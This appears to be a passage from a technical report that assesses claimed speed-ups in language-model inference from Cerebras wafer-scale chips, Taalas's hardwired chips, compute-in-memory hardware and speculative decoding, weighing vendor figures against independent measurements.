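Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because a weight is zero. Without that assumption, the rate is 15.6 quadrillion, about as much as sixteen H100s, though the chip uses enough silicon to make more than fifty. The shortfall matters little for writing tokens but more for reading a long prompt, when the chip can process all the tokens at once and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Cerebras has begun using AMD's GPUs for that work, its chief executive said in CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026).

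### GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second

Until mid-2026, the fastest services ran open models or small ones. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes OpenAI's first model on Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, a cut-down programming model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. In June, OpenAI announced that it would also run its strongest model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes the resulting service, which opened to selected business customers in August. OpenAI promises up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies that the standard service runs at about 54 tokens per second.

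At 750 tokens per second, the model writes 90 times as fast as a person thinks by Steinhardt's measure, the closest a leading model has come to the forecast speed. Cerebras (2026) states that the model has the same weights, number format and reasoning settings as on OpenAI's standard service. Cerebras splits the model's layers across several wafers, but does not say how many wafers it uses or how large the model is. It says the wafers repeat the whole sequence of layers up to 750 times per second, which would mean one token per 1.3-millisecond pass.

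Every speed published for this service comes from one of the two companies, and the advertised "up to 750 tokens per second" is a maximum. When Cerebras timed whole tasks, the fast version was 5.6 times as fast as the standard one on professional assignments of matched quality, and 6.9 times as fast on difficult exam questions. Both gains are at most half of the advertised 14-fold speed-up. Some of the difference must be time spent on things other than writing, such as running tools. But Cerebras chose the exam questions because the model's own work takes up most of the time on them, so the average speed may well have been below 750 tokens per second. If writing took all of the time, a 6.9-fold gain would correspond to about 370 tokens per second.

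Few customers have been able to check how fast the chips are. In November, the chief executive of Cerebras said the company lacked the capacity for a broad launch, CNA reported.

OpenAI has since offered Ultrafast versions of newer models, but at least one of them runs on GPUs. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on Nvidia's own blog, reports that the Ultrafast version of the stronger GPT-6 Astra runs up to eight times as fast as the standard version on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The post doesn't give a speed in tokens per second. If the standard version is the one that Artificial Analysis timed at 45 to 49 tokens per second, the Ultrafast version reaches up to about 360 to 390, or 43 to 47 times Steinhardt's human rate.

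The Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol, too, may run on Nvidia GPUs, according to a SemiAnalysis report relayed in Formosa Deportiva's *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Cerebras remained a close partner, which does not settle which chips the model runs on. On 24 November, OpenAI's documentation page *Fast mode* directed customers who wanted more speed to the Ultrafast versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It did not list one for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship.

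The wafer's lead over GPUs therefore looks much smaller than it did in August. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras is about twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell, if both companies' maximum figures hold. The models differ, so the difference due to hardware may be larger or smaller. According to Harris, OpenAI used its own models to improve the programs that run on the GPUs, so part of the GPUs' gain came from software.

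Cerebras also has a faster machine, the CS-4, which contains three wafers of the same design running at twice the clock rate. Each wafer has twice the bandwidth but still only 44 gigabytes of SRAM. SemiAnalysis expects the CS-4 to nearly double the speed for each user, all else being equal, which would bring GPT-5.6 Sol to about 1,500 tokens per second.

The company's claims for very large models are harder to assess. Cerebras advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models of over 50 trillion weights, but Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* reports the same claim with a figure of 10 trillion. At one byte per weight, 50 trillion weights would fill more than 1,100 wafers. Cerebras puts the delay between wafers at 2 microseconds, so passing through all of them in turn would take 2.3 milliseconds per token, too long for even 500 tokens per second. The claim can be true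 only if many wafers work on each layer in parallel, as they could in a mixture of experts. With 10 trillion weights, the wafers could work one after another, because the transfers would take less than half a millisecond per token.

### Tests from outside the companies

In November 2024, Artificial Analysis measured the open model Llama 3.1 405B running at 969 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras kept the weights at two bytes each, so they would fill at least 19 wafers. By Steinhardt's measure, the model wrote 117 times as fast as a person thinks, though it was much weaker than today's flagship models.

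Cerebras's speed advantage over GPUs depends heavily on which GPU service it is compared with. In a May 2025 test, Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion weights, ran at 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras's wafer-scale hardware and at 54 on Microsoft's cloud, a ratio of 47. That same month, Nvidia reached 1,038 tokens per second with eight Blackwell GPUs and specially tuned software, which reduced the ratio to 2.4.

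Academic researchers have also written their own software for the wafer. In *WaferLLM* (2025), Congjie He and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research explain why the wafer is hard to program. It has hundreds of thousands of cores, each with only about 48 kilobytes of memory. Messages take far longer to reach a distant core than a neighbouring one, and each core can keep only a few message routes.

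Their system cuts each matrix into small tiles, one per core. After the cores multiply their tiles, small groups of cores add up their results, and then the groups combine theirs. This makes the longest chain of messages shorter than it would be if the sum passed along a whole row. New KV cache entries would otherwise fill the last row of cores while the others still had space, so the system shifts older entries to other rows to keep the load even.

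He et al. brought the time per token below one millisecond for a model with 8 billion weights on the WSE-2, the predecessor of the current wafer. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix ran 606 times as fast as on an A100, which is made with the same generation of transistors. The whole model ran only 10 to 20 times as fast as on groups of A100s.

The drop from 606 to about 15 is partly because the baseline changes from one GPU to several, and partly because delays between multiplications take up most of the time once the multiplications are very fast. The experiment confirms that people outside Cerebras can get more than 1,000 tokens per second from a wafer. But its model has 8 billion weights and fits on one wafer, so we can't infer much from it about models that need twenty.

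### Weights in the wiring

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, went further and gave up programmability. Its first chip, the HC1, which it announced in February 2026, runs a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. The factory sets the model's weights when it lays down the wiring, and the arithmetic takes place right where each weight sits. (The next section covers other hardware of this kind.)

The company measured the HC1 at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, or one token every 59 microseconds. The model has 32 layers, each with four multiplications done one after another, so each multiplication takes less than half a microsecond, including whatever happens before the next can start. Eight H200 GPUs need about ten times as long just to exchange their results. A conventional chip that reads the weights from memory would have to read 136 trillion of them per second to match the HC1. At the HC1's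 precision, that is 50 to 100 terabytes per second, or 15 to 30 times what an H100 can read.

Taalas stored the model's weights at very low precision, some in 3 bits and others in 6. A 3-bit weight can take only eight different values. The company acknowledged that its version gives worse answers than the same model on GPUs. The fastest chip therefore runs a weakened copy of a small 2024 model that was itself far below human ability.

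The test also used short texts, about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. This model's KV cache takes 65 kilobytes per token at one byte per number, so 2,000 tokens need 131 megabytes, which fits on a large chip. A 30,000-token chain of thought would need 2 gigabytes, four times the SRAM of Nvidia's Groq chip. A single chip of ordinary size could hold that only if the cache were stored far more compactly.

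Taalas planned to release a medium-sized reasoning model in the spring of 2026 and a frontier model the following winter, on a second generation of chips that hold more weights each. Its published speed for a large model, about 12,000 tokens per second, came from a simulation of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, running on about 30 chips. The HC1 spends 1.8 microseconds on each layer. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, so at the same pace it would reach about 8,900 tokens per second before counting any delay between chips. The simulation therefore assumes that much wider layers will run about a third faster than the small ones do now. Even if the simulated speed is several times too high, a hardwired model of that size would be much faster than the wafer. But no speed measured on a small model can confirm the simulation, because the HC1 has never passed a token from chip to chip.

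### Long texts and short-lived models

The wafer has more room than the HC1, but still not much. Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight fits on two wafers and leaves 18 gigabytes free. At 164 kilobytes per token, that holds 110,000 tokens of text, shared by all users. One agent with a large code base in its context could fill most of that space. A single Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and could hold the same model with 1.3 million tokens.

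Cerebras supplements each wafer with six terabytes of ordinary memory in a separate computer. This memory can hold the KV caches of paused conversations, but its link to the wafer is about 140,000 times slower than the wafer's own SRAM. Moving a 16-gigabyte cache over the links of two wafers takes about 55 milliseconds. A user would hardly notice this delay at the start of a request, but repeating it for every token would make generation too slow. An operator who wants both long texts and high speed must buy more wafers, which also lengthens each token's path.

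A hardwired chip can only ever run one model, though Taalas can store small corrections to it in SRAM. The company says it can turn a finished model into chips in about two months, because only two layers of the wiring change. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol became public, so a hardwired version of Sol might have reached customers at about the time a better model did.

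This is less of a problem for routine work, because once a model can do a job well, a chip that runs it at 12,000 tokens per second stays useful after better models appear. But the forecast of a hundredfold speed-up is about AI that matches people in general ability, and the first such systems will probably be replaced quickly.

### Which GPU, and how many users?

Makers of fast chips often compare them with "GPUs", but a GPU has no single speed. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that this claim is based on one model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, and that the GPU systems are unnamed. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* gives the CS-4's speed on this model as more than 4,400 tokens per second, so the GPUs must have delivered about 150.

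Nvidia expected one of its racks to serve the same model to about 50,000 users at once, generating 1.5 million tokens per second in total, or 30 per user. Against that baseline, the CS-4 is almost 150 times as fast, rather than 30 times. But Nvidia set up the rack for total throughput, so the higher ratio mostly reflects how many people share the GPUs.

The model is also easier to run fast than its name suggests, because it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token.

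Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol runs 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as the fast version of Claude Opus 4.8. The rivals' speeds come from Artificial Analysis, which is better than Cerebras choosing them itself. But the paper compares Cerebras' maximum speed with speeds that an outsider measured in normal use. The models also differ, so the ratios reflect the models as much as the chips.

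Xie and colleagues found that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs had 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user got 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each got 120. Both comparisons hold each user's speed fixed, so the individual user waits as long as before. The result still matters for speed, because owners can now offer 120 tokens per second without leaving most of the machine idle.

The next table compares each specialised chip with a slow and a fast GPU baseline for the same model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the fast baseline is OpenAI's Fast mode, which presumably runs on GPUs and is up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baselines are Taneja and colleagues' single-user measurements on one and eight H200s.

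| Model | Specialised chip, tokens per second | Gain over the slow baseline | Gain over the fast baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 (Cerebras) | 14 times (standard service) | 6 times (Fast mode) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 2,522 (Cerebras) | 47 times (Microsoft's cloud) | 2.4 times (eight tuned GPUs) |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5 billion weights used per token | 4,400 (Cerebras) | 150 times (50,000 users per rack) | 30 times (unnamed GPUs) |
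| Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 (Taalas) | 46 times (one GPU) | 20 times (eight tuned GPUs) |

Specialized chips are a hundred times faster than ordinary GPU serving only when the model does little computation per token and the GPUs are serving many users at once. Taalas's chip would also reach that gain on Llama 3.1 8B if each GPU user got fewer than 170 tokens per second, which could easily happen in a large batch, though Taalas reduced the precision of the model's weights as well. For a frontier model, the largest claimed gain is 14 times, so a hundredfold gain would require a further factor of seven.

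A forecaster cannot simply multiply the factor of 14 by any speed-up from better GPU software. Ordinary services are slow largely because many users share each machine, and an owner can put fewer users on each GPU machine too, as the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra shows. The wafer ran large models about two to six times as fast as GPUs that engineers had tuned for speed.

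## Could computing inside memory add another factor of a hundred?

Wafer-sized and hardwired chips are fast because they keep a model's weights close to the circuits that multiply them. Compute-in-memory hardware does the arithmetic inside the memory cells that hold the weights, or directly beside them. Its developers mostly advertise energy savings, and some of their projections exceed a factor of a hundred. Whether such savings would also make a model run faster depends on where the energy goes and what else takes time.

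### The energy cost of moving a number

On a modern chip, one 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to figures that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Reading a single bit from DRAM, the kind of memory that HBM consists of, takes about 5 picojoules. A weight of one byte therefore costs 40 picojoules to fetch, while the multiplication and addition that use it cost 0.3. (The survey by Patel and Singh (2026), *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, gives a ratio closer to a thousand, but for 64-bit numbers and an older generation of chips.)

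At these rates, fetching the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B takes 2.8 joules, and the arithmetic for each token takes 0.02. For a GPU serving one user, which fetches the weights for every token, a machine that never moved its weights could save more than 99 per cent of the energy. A GPU serving many users fetches the weights once for the whole batch. With 64 users, each token's share of the fetching falls to 0.04 joules, only twice the energy of the arithmetic. Savings above 99 per cent or close to it are therefore available only when a GPU serves one user or a few, which is also how its owner has to run it for high serial speed.

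Chips that hold their weights in SRAM already achieve much of this energy saving. In *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning*, Vahdatpour and Zhang (2026) put the energy of a DRAM access at about 200 times that of a multiply-add, and an SRAM access at about 10 times. Fetching weights from SRAM instead of DRAM therefore uses about a twentieth of the energy. Removing the SRAM access as well would cut the combined energy of fetching and arithmetic by a factor of about 11, if the arithmetic used the same energy as before.

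### Multiplying with Ohm's law

The most radical form of compute-in-memory replaces digital arithmetic with electric currents. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 3, and two outputs. The first output has weights 1 and 2, so it should be 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The second has weights 3 and −1, so it should be 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3.

The hardware is a grid with a horizontal wire for each input, a vertical wire for each output and a memory cell at each crossing. Engineers set each cell's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, in proportion to a weight. In this example, a weight of 1 corresponds to a conductance of 10 microsiemens. The inputs arrive as voltages, with 0.1 volts for each unit, so inputs of 2 and 3 put 0.2 and 0.3 volts on the two horizontal wires.

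By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance. The first cell on the first vertical wire passes 0.2 volts × 10 microsiemens = 2 microamperes, and the second passes 0.3 × 20 = 6. Both currents flow into the same wire and add up to 8 microamperes without any adding circuit. At the end of the wire, an analog-to-digital converter measures the current and outputs the number 8.

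A conductance can't be negative, so the second output needs a pair of wires. The weight of 3 is on the positive wire and produces 0.2 × 30 = 6 microamperes. The weight of −1 is on the negative wire and produces 0.3 × 10 = 3 microamperes. Subtracting the negative wire's current from the positive wire's gives 3 microamperes.

A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications and the accompanying additions in one such step, without moving any weights. Some chips represent larger inputs with longer pulses instead of higher voltages, and some measure a voltage at the end instead of a current.

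Digital compute-in-memory keeps the weights in SRAM and puts ordinary logic circuits among or beside the cells. The results are exact, but each weight takes up more area. Other designs put small processors beside the banks of a DRAM chip, where they can read much more data per second than the chip can send out through its pins. Vahdatpour and Zhang report that such designs have greatly sped up attention in research, but say that low precision, heat and the need to refresh the cells limit their practical use.

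### Two analog chips

*A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes NeuRRAM, one of the best-known analog chips. Its cells are made of a material whose conductance changes under a strong voltage pulse and then stays roughly constant, even without power. The chip has about three million cells in 48 grids and uses two cells per weight.

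Wan and colleagues ran every test on the actual NeuRRAM chip, which was unusual in this field. The chip correctly classified 85.7 per cent of small photographs and 99.0 per cent of handwritten digits, about as well as ordinary software with 4-bit weights. But the largest network had only 281,000 weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 28,000 times as many.

The product of NeuRRAM's energy and delay was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower than that of earlier resistive-memory chips, but its energy figures don't include a comparison with GPUs. The measurement assumes every cell in a grid is in use, but the photograph network filled less than 18 per cent of the cells. It also leaves out the energy for moving results between grids.

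Wan and colleagues expected this product to fall by another factor of 100 to 1,000 if the chip had 7-nanometre features instead of 130-nanometre ones. A hundredfold fall could mean a tenth of the energy and a tenth of the delay. Digital chips also improved greatly over the same manufacturing generations, so the projection doesn't imply a hundredfold lead over them.

IBM's 64-core chip is closer to a modern accelerator. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) presented it in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*. Its cells contain a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy, and short pulses of current set how much of it is in each state. The chip did 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fastest mode, but that mode was not accurate enough for the team's experiments. They ran all of them in a mode that makes four measurements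 instead of one, in which the chip did 2.48 trillion operations per joule.

The figure falls again when the chip runs a working network. The largest network on the chip had 4.1 million weights and wrote captions for images, one word per step. Each step used 5.24 microjoules and involved at most about 8.2 million operations, two for each weight. That is at most 1.6 trillion operations per joule, a sixth of the headline figure. Much of the extra energy goes to the digital circuits around the grids.

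How this compares with a GPU depends on the batch size. If a GPU fetches each one-byte weight for a single user, the 40 picojoules of fetching alone limit it to 0.05 trillion operations per joule. IBM's chip does 30 to 200 times better, depending on which of its three figures one uses. But a B200 with a full batch and 4-bit numbers peaks at 9 to 10 trillion operations per joule, about the same as the IBM chip's best figure. (This excludes operations the GPU can skip because a weight is zero.) The B200 comes from a much newer production line, so a new analog chip would do better than IBM's, but much of the advantage in the single-user case comes from the GPU being underused.

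### NorthPole and Corsair

The digital designs have come much further towards running language models. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip, divides 192 megabytes of memory and its arithmetic circuits among 256 small cores, so nearly all data stay where the chip uses them. Another 32 megabytes hold data entering or leaving the chip. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 such chips, each on its own card. The rack draws 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling.

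An 8-billion-weight model, at 4 bits per weight, takes up 84 NorthPole cards. It produces a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users, or about 360 tokens per second in each chain of thought. The single H200 GPU that Taneja and colleagues tested ran a model of this size almost exactly as fast for one user. NorthPole serves 28 users at that speed with an older generation of transistors, but it doesn't run a single chain of thought any faster.

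Reading the weights takes only a small part of the time. Each card holds about 48 megabytes of them and can read 13 terabytes per second, so reading its share takes less than 4 microseconds, but a token spends around 33 microseconds on each card on average. The remaining time must go to arithmetic, attention and sending results to the next card over an ordinary server connection. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights on 16 cards, needs about one millisecond per token. DeBole and colleagues also calculated that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would fit on 440 cards, but they give no speed for it.

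The start-up d-Matrix sells a card of this type called Corsair. At launch, d-Matrix (2024) claimed one millisecond per token for Llama 3 8B on a single server and two milliseconds for Llama 3 70B on a rack. The 70B figure would give each of about 60 simultaneous users 500 tokens per second, or 60 times Steinhardt's human rate. On its product page, the company also claims 20 times lower latency than an H100 and 20 times better power efficiency, but it labels such figures as preliminary or as projections.

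Slides by d-Matrix (2025) show that efficiency falls between the computing circuit and the finished product. The in-memory circuits do 38 trillion operations per joule. The whole card does 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second at up to 600 watts, which is 4 trillion per joule. With 4-bit numbers, it does 16 trillion per joule.

Each card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM that it can read at 150 terabytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory that it can read at 0.4 terabytes per second. A model that spills into the ordinary memory loses nearly all of the speed. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B needs the SRAM of at least five servers. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025* reports d-Matrix's own observation that, once memory bandwidth is high, the delay in exchanging results between chips matters more and more. GPUs have the same problem.

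In June 2026, d-Matrix announced full production of Corsair and cited a test by another company, Gimlet Labs, in which adding Corsair cards to GPUs cut a response time from 24 seconds to less than two. The test also used a software technique that produces several tokens per pass, so it doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from the memory design.

### Designs that exist only in simulation

The largest gains on language models come from simulations. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CIMERA*, designed an analog accelerator around a new kind of memory cell. They built and measured a small grid of these cells and simulated the rest of the machine. At 8 bits per weight, the accelerator produced 273 tokens per joule with a 1-billion-weight model, compared with 11.2 for an H100. With a 13-billion-weight model, it produced 11.5, compared with 1.2 for the H100. Its advantage fell from about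 25 times to about 10 times as the model grew.

The H100 in this comparison was probably heavily underused. In the earlier example with 64 users, two H100s could in theory generate 5,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model. Real systems reach 20 to 50 per cent of that, or 0.7 to 1.8 tokens per joule at 700 watts per GPU. This is about the same as CIMERA's baseline, but for a model more than five times as large. Against an H100 with a full batch, the tenfold advantage might shrink to a factor of one to three.

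CIMERA also ran the 13-billion-weight model at only 192 tokens per second, which Chong and colleagues describe as similar to the H100's throughput. This is the clearest case of a large energy saving without a gain in speed.

In *CHIPSMORE*, Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a second machine, which can serve several requests at once. On a 7-billion-weight model, it was up to 27 times as energy-efficient as an H100, but its throughput was at most 2.38 times as high. Other simulations show larger efficiency gains. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) cite a projection of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100, for models that fit entirely into the memory grids.

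Simulations of analog hardware tend to overstate its accuracy. When Wan and colleagues simulated their network for classifying photographs with only the two kinds of error that earlier papers usually included, the predicted accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than they then measured on the NeuRRAM chip. The chip had at least seven kinds of error, including voltage lost along the wires and interference between wires that switch at the same time.

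### Why the saving shrinks

If multiplying by fixed weights takes 80 per cent of a machine's energy, and compute-in-memory reduces that energy to zero, the other 20 per cent remains and the machine becomes five times as efficient. For a hundredfold gain, the multiplication must have taken 99 per cent of the energy. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, and it holds for time as well as for energy.

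The first part that remains is the converters, which use 92 per cent of the power in CIMERA's basic unit. The memory grid uses 3.5 per cent, so even a memory cell that needed no energy would hardly change the total. Designers can use converters with fewer bits, which take less energy but round the results more coarsely. They can also share converters, but this takes longer than reading all the columns at once. CIMERA has 16 converters for 128 columns, so each one reads eight columns in turn.

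The KV cache poses another problem because it changes with every token. Llama 3 70B adds about 164,000 numbers to it per token. Setting a resistive cell to the right conductance takes several pulses, with a measurement after each, and Wan and colleagues estimated an average of 56 microseconds per cell for a fully integrated chip. At two cells per number, one token's entries would take 18 seconds if the chip wrote one cell at a time. To keep up with 830 tokens per second, it would have to write about 15,000 cells at once. Repeated writing would also eventually wear the cells out.

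Analog designs therefore leave attention to digital circuits, with the cache in SRAM or DRAM. After 100,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B's weights account for 81 per cent of the data that each pass reads, and its cache for the rest. By Amdahl's law, if reading the weights took no time but the machine still read the cache from HBM, total reading time would fall by a factor of 5.3. After only 1,500 tokens the factor would be almost 300, so a test with a short context can make the same machine look more than fifty times better. In smaller models, the cache outgrows the weights at a shorter context. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, and its cache would exceed that at 128,000 tokens.

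Analog grids also hold few weights for their size. IBM's chip stores 4.2 million on 144 square millimetres. Llama 3 70B would need almost 17,000 such chips, or 2.4 square metres of silicon, whereas its weights fit into the HBM of a single H100 at one byte each. Le Gallo and colleagues themselves call for much denser cells, perhaps in stacked layers. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse, since every expert needs its own cells even though most experts are idle for a given token.

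### Keeping the answers right

An analog weight never exactly matches the value the developers intended. In NeuRRAM, conductances shifted within a second of programming, with a standard deviation of up to about a tenth of the full range. In IBM's chip, they keep falling over time. Applying one correction factor to all cells can compensate for the average fall, but each cell drifts at its own rate, so the errors still grow. Soon after programming, the IBM chip calculated about as precisely as a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

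The usual remedy is to train the network with artificial noise until it tolerates the errors. This raised the accuracy of NeuRRAM's photograph network from 25 to 86 per cent. Retraining a large language model this way is expensive. One earlier project needed billions of tokens of text, and the model's owner must have suitable training data.

Karfakis and Gupta found a way to avoid it. One part of their method deals with the converters, which can distinguish only a fixed number of levels. If four columns produce the outputs 8, 0, 0 and 0, the converters must cover the range up to 8, so their steps are coarse. The method instead makes each wire carry half the sum of the four outputs, with suitable plus and minus signs. The wires then carry 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the converters can use steps half as large. Digital circuits then undo the mixing with a few additions and subtractions. Since the mixing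 is itself a matrix multiplication, an engineer can work it into the weights before programming the chip, so it adds no analog work.

A similar mixing of the inputs evens out the weights, so one unusually large weight doesn't squeeze the others into a small part of the conductance range. The method also subtracts the average input beforehand and adds its known effect back digitally, so the noisy hardware doesn't process this constant part.

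The tests used simulated resistive memory, one day after programming, with 6-bit converters. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, scored 74.4 per cent on a set of tasks with ordinary arithmetic, 27.0 per cent on the simulated analog hardware without correction, and 72.2 per cent with the correction method. An image model improved from 37.4 to 82.9 per cent, compared with 84.5 on ordinary hardware. If real chips behave like the simulation, an owner could load an existing model of moderate size without retraining it. A loss of two points may be acceptable for many jobs, but it is a problem for the forecast because a model that only just matches a person would fall slightly short. The tests also do not show how errors add up over a chain of thought with tens of thousands of tokens.

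### How much efficiency physics allows

Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary digital chips could eventually do about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as in 2023. The estimate starts from Rolf Landauer's 1961 discovery that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

A transistor that switched with so little energy would make constant mistakes, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times as much. The simplest 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a given operation, and control circuits could raise that number to 3,000. Counting only the energy used by transistors, a joule would then allow about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, with an uncertainty of more than a factor of 50 in either direction. Charging the wires between the transistors also takes energy, which lowers the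 estimate further. Wires are hard to improve, and their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in ten or twenty years.

A hundredfold gain in energy efficiency is therefore physically possible with conventional transistors. But the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled only about every 2.7 years for a fixed number format, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take about 18 years.

Analog grids don't multiply with transistors, so this estimate doesn't apply to them directly, but their converters are made of transistors and their wires still need charging. Chips could also get below Landauer's limit if they never erased anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this as the only way around the limit. It must be possible to reconstruct the inputs of each step from its outputs, and special circuits must recover the energy instead of turning it into heat. Ho and colleagues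 left such reversible chips out of their estimate because the chips would require a complete redesign, and they don't matter for a forecast about the next few years.

### From energy to speed

Lower energy use can increase speed indirectly. A cooler chip can run at a higher clock rate, and an owner who pays less for electricity can afford smaller batches. But using less energy per step doesn't by itself make the steps shorter or fewer.

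Analog grids themselves are fast. In the accurate mode of IBM's chip, all 64 grids complete a multiplication in about half a microsecond. A full step of the caption network, including the digital work, took 1.43 microseconds. If each of the 320 successive multiplications in Llama 3 70B took that long, a token would take 0.46 milliseconds, and the model would write about 2,200 tokens per second. However, a matrix with 8,000 rows and columns would need about 16 of IBM's chips, which would have to add up their partial results after each multiplication. If each exchange took 4.5 microseconds, as on GPUs, the speed would fall to about 500 tokens per second.

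The table compares the serial speeds of the systems in this section with Taneja and colleagues' measurements on ordinary GPUs. The human rate is Steinhardt's 8.3 tokens per second.

| System | Kind of evidence | Weights in the model | Tokens per second in one chain | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | Measured | 3 billion | 1,000 | 120 |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | Measured | 8 billion | 360 | 43 |
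| Corsair, one server | Maker's claim | 8 billion | 1,000 | 120 |
| Corsair, one rack | Maker's claim | 70 billion | 500 | 60 |
| CIMERA | Simulated | 1 billion | 970 | 117 |
| CIMERA | Simulated | 13 billion | 190 | 23 |
| One H200 GPU | Measured | 8 billion | 370 | 44 |
| Eight H200 GPUs | Measured | 8 billion | 700 | 84 |

None of these systems is even twice as fast as eight GPUs on a model of the same size, and the hardwired chip from Taalas runs an 8-billion-weight model 17 times as fast as Corsair is supposed to. A forecaster also can't multiply the gains from compute-in-memory by those from the wafer or from hardwired weights, because all three reduce the same delay, the time spent fetching weights from distant memory.

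The 2026 surveys don't predict a leap either. Patel and Singh call processing in or near memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory bottleneck, but they expect it to supplement GPUs in data centres, not replace them. Vahdatpour and Zhang complain that published comparisons often rely on idealised measurements that understate the energy real systems use.

Computing inside memory may work well alongside other chips. The fastest chips have little room for the KV cache, and processors beside DRAM banks could compute attention where the cache is stored. That would help a fast model keep its speed as its chain of thought grows, but it would not raise the model's initial speed.

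## How much speed can software still add?

Faster chips shorten each forward pass, while software can also reduce the number of passes. The wait for an answer is the number of tokens in it, times the passes per token, times the time per pass. In the earlier example, 30,000 tokens of reasoning take ten minutes at one pass per token and 20 milliseconds per pass. If each pass yielded three tokens and the model needed half as many tokens, the same machine would finish in 100 seconds.

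### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass of the large model. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The check takes little more time than producing one token, because the hardware reads the weights once for all the predicted tokens and its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

The check can be done with no loss of quality, because it can make each possible text exactly as likely as if the large model had written alone. Suppose the draft model proposes the word "cat" with a probability of 50 per cent, while the large model would have written it with a probability of 30 per cent. The program then accepts the guess 60 per cent of the time, so "cat" appears in 30 per cent of cases. After a rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the words that the draft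 model rated too low.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, calculated how much this saves. Each pass yields at least one token, because the large model supplies one where the accepted guesses end. If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the draft contains γ guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ, or (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α). With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, that is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 tokens per pass.

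| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass, 4 guesses | Tokens per pass, 16 guesses | Limit for endless drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 100 |

Drafting also takes time, so *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) makes the usual correction of dividing the speed-up by 1 + γ*c*, where γ is the number of guesses and *c* is the time for one guess as a share of a full pass. If a guess takes 5 per cent of a pass and the acceptance rate is 80 per cent, four guesses make the model 2.8 times as fast, eight make it 3.1 times as fast, and sixteen only 2.7 times.

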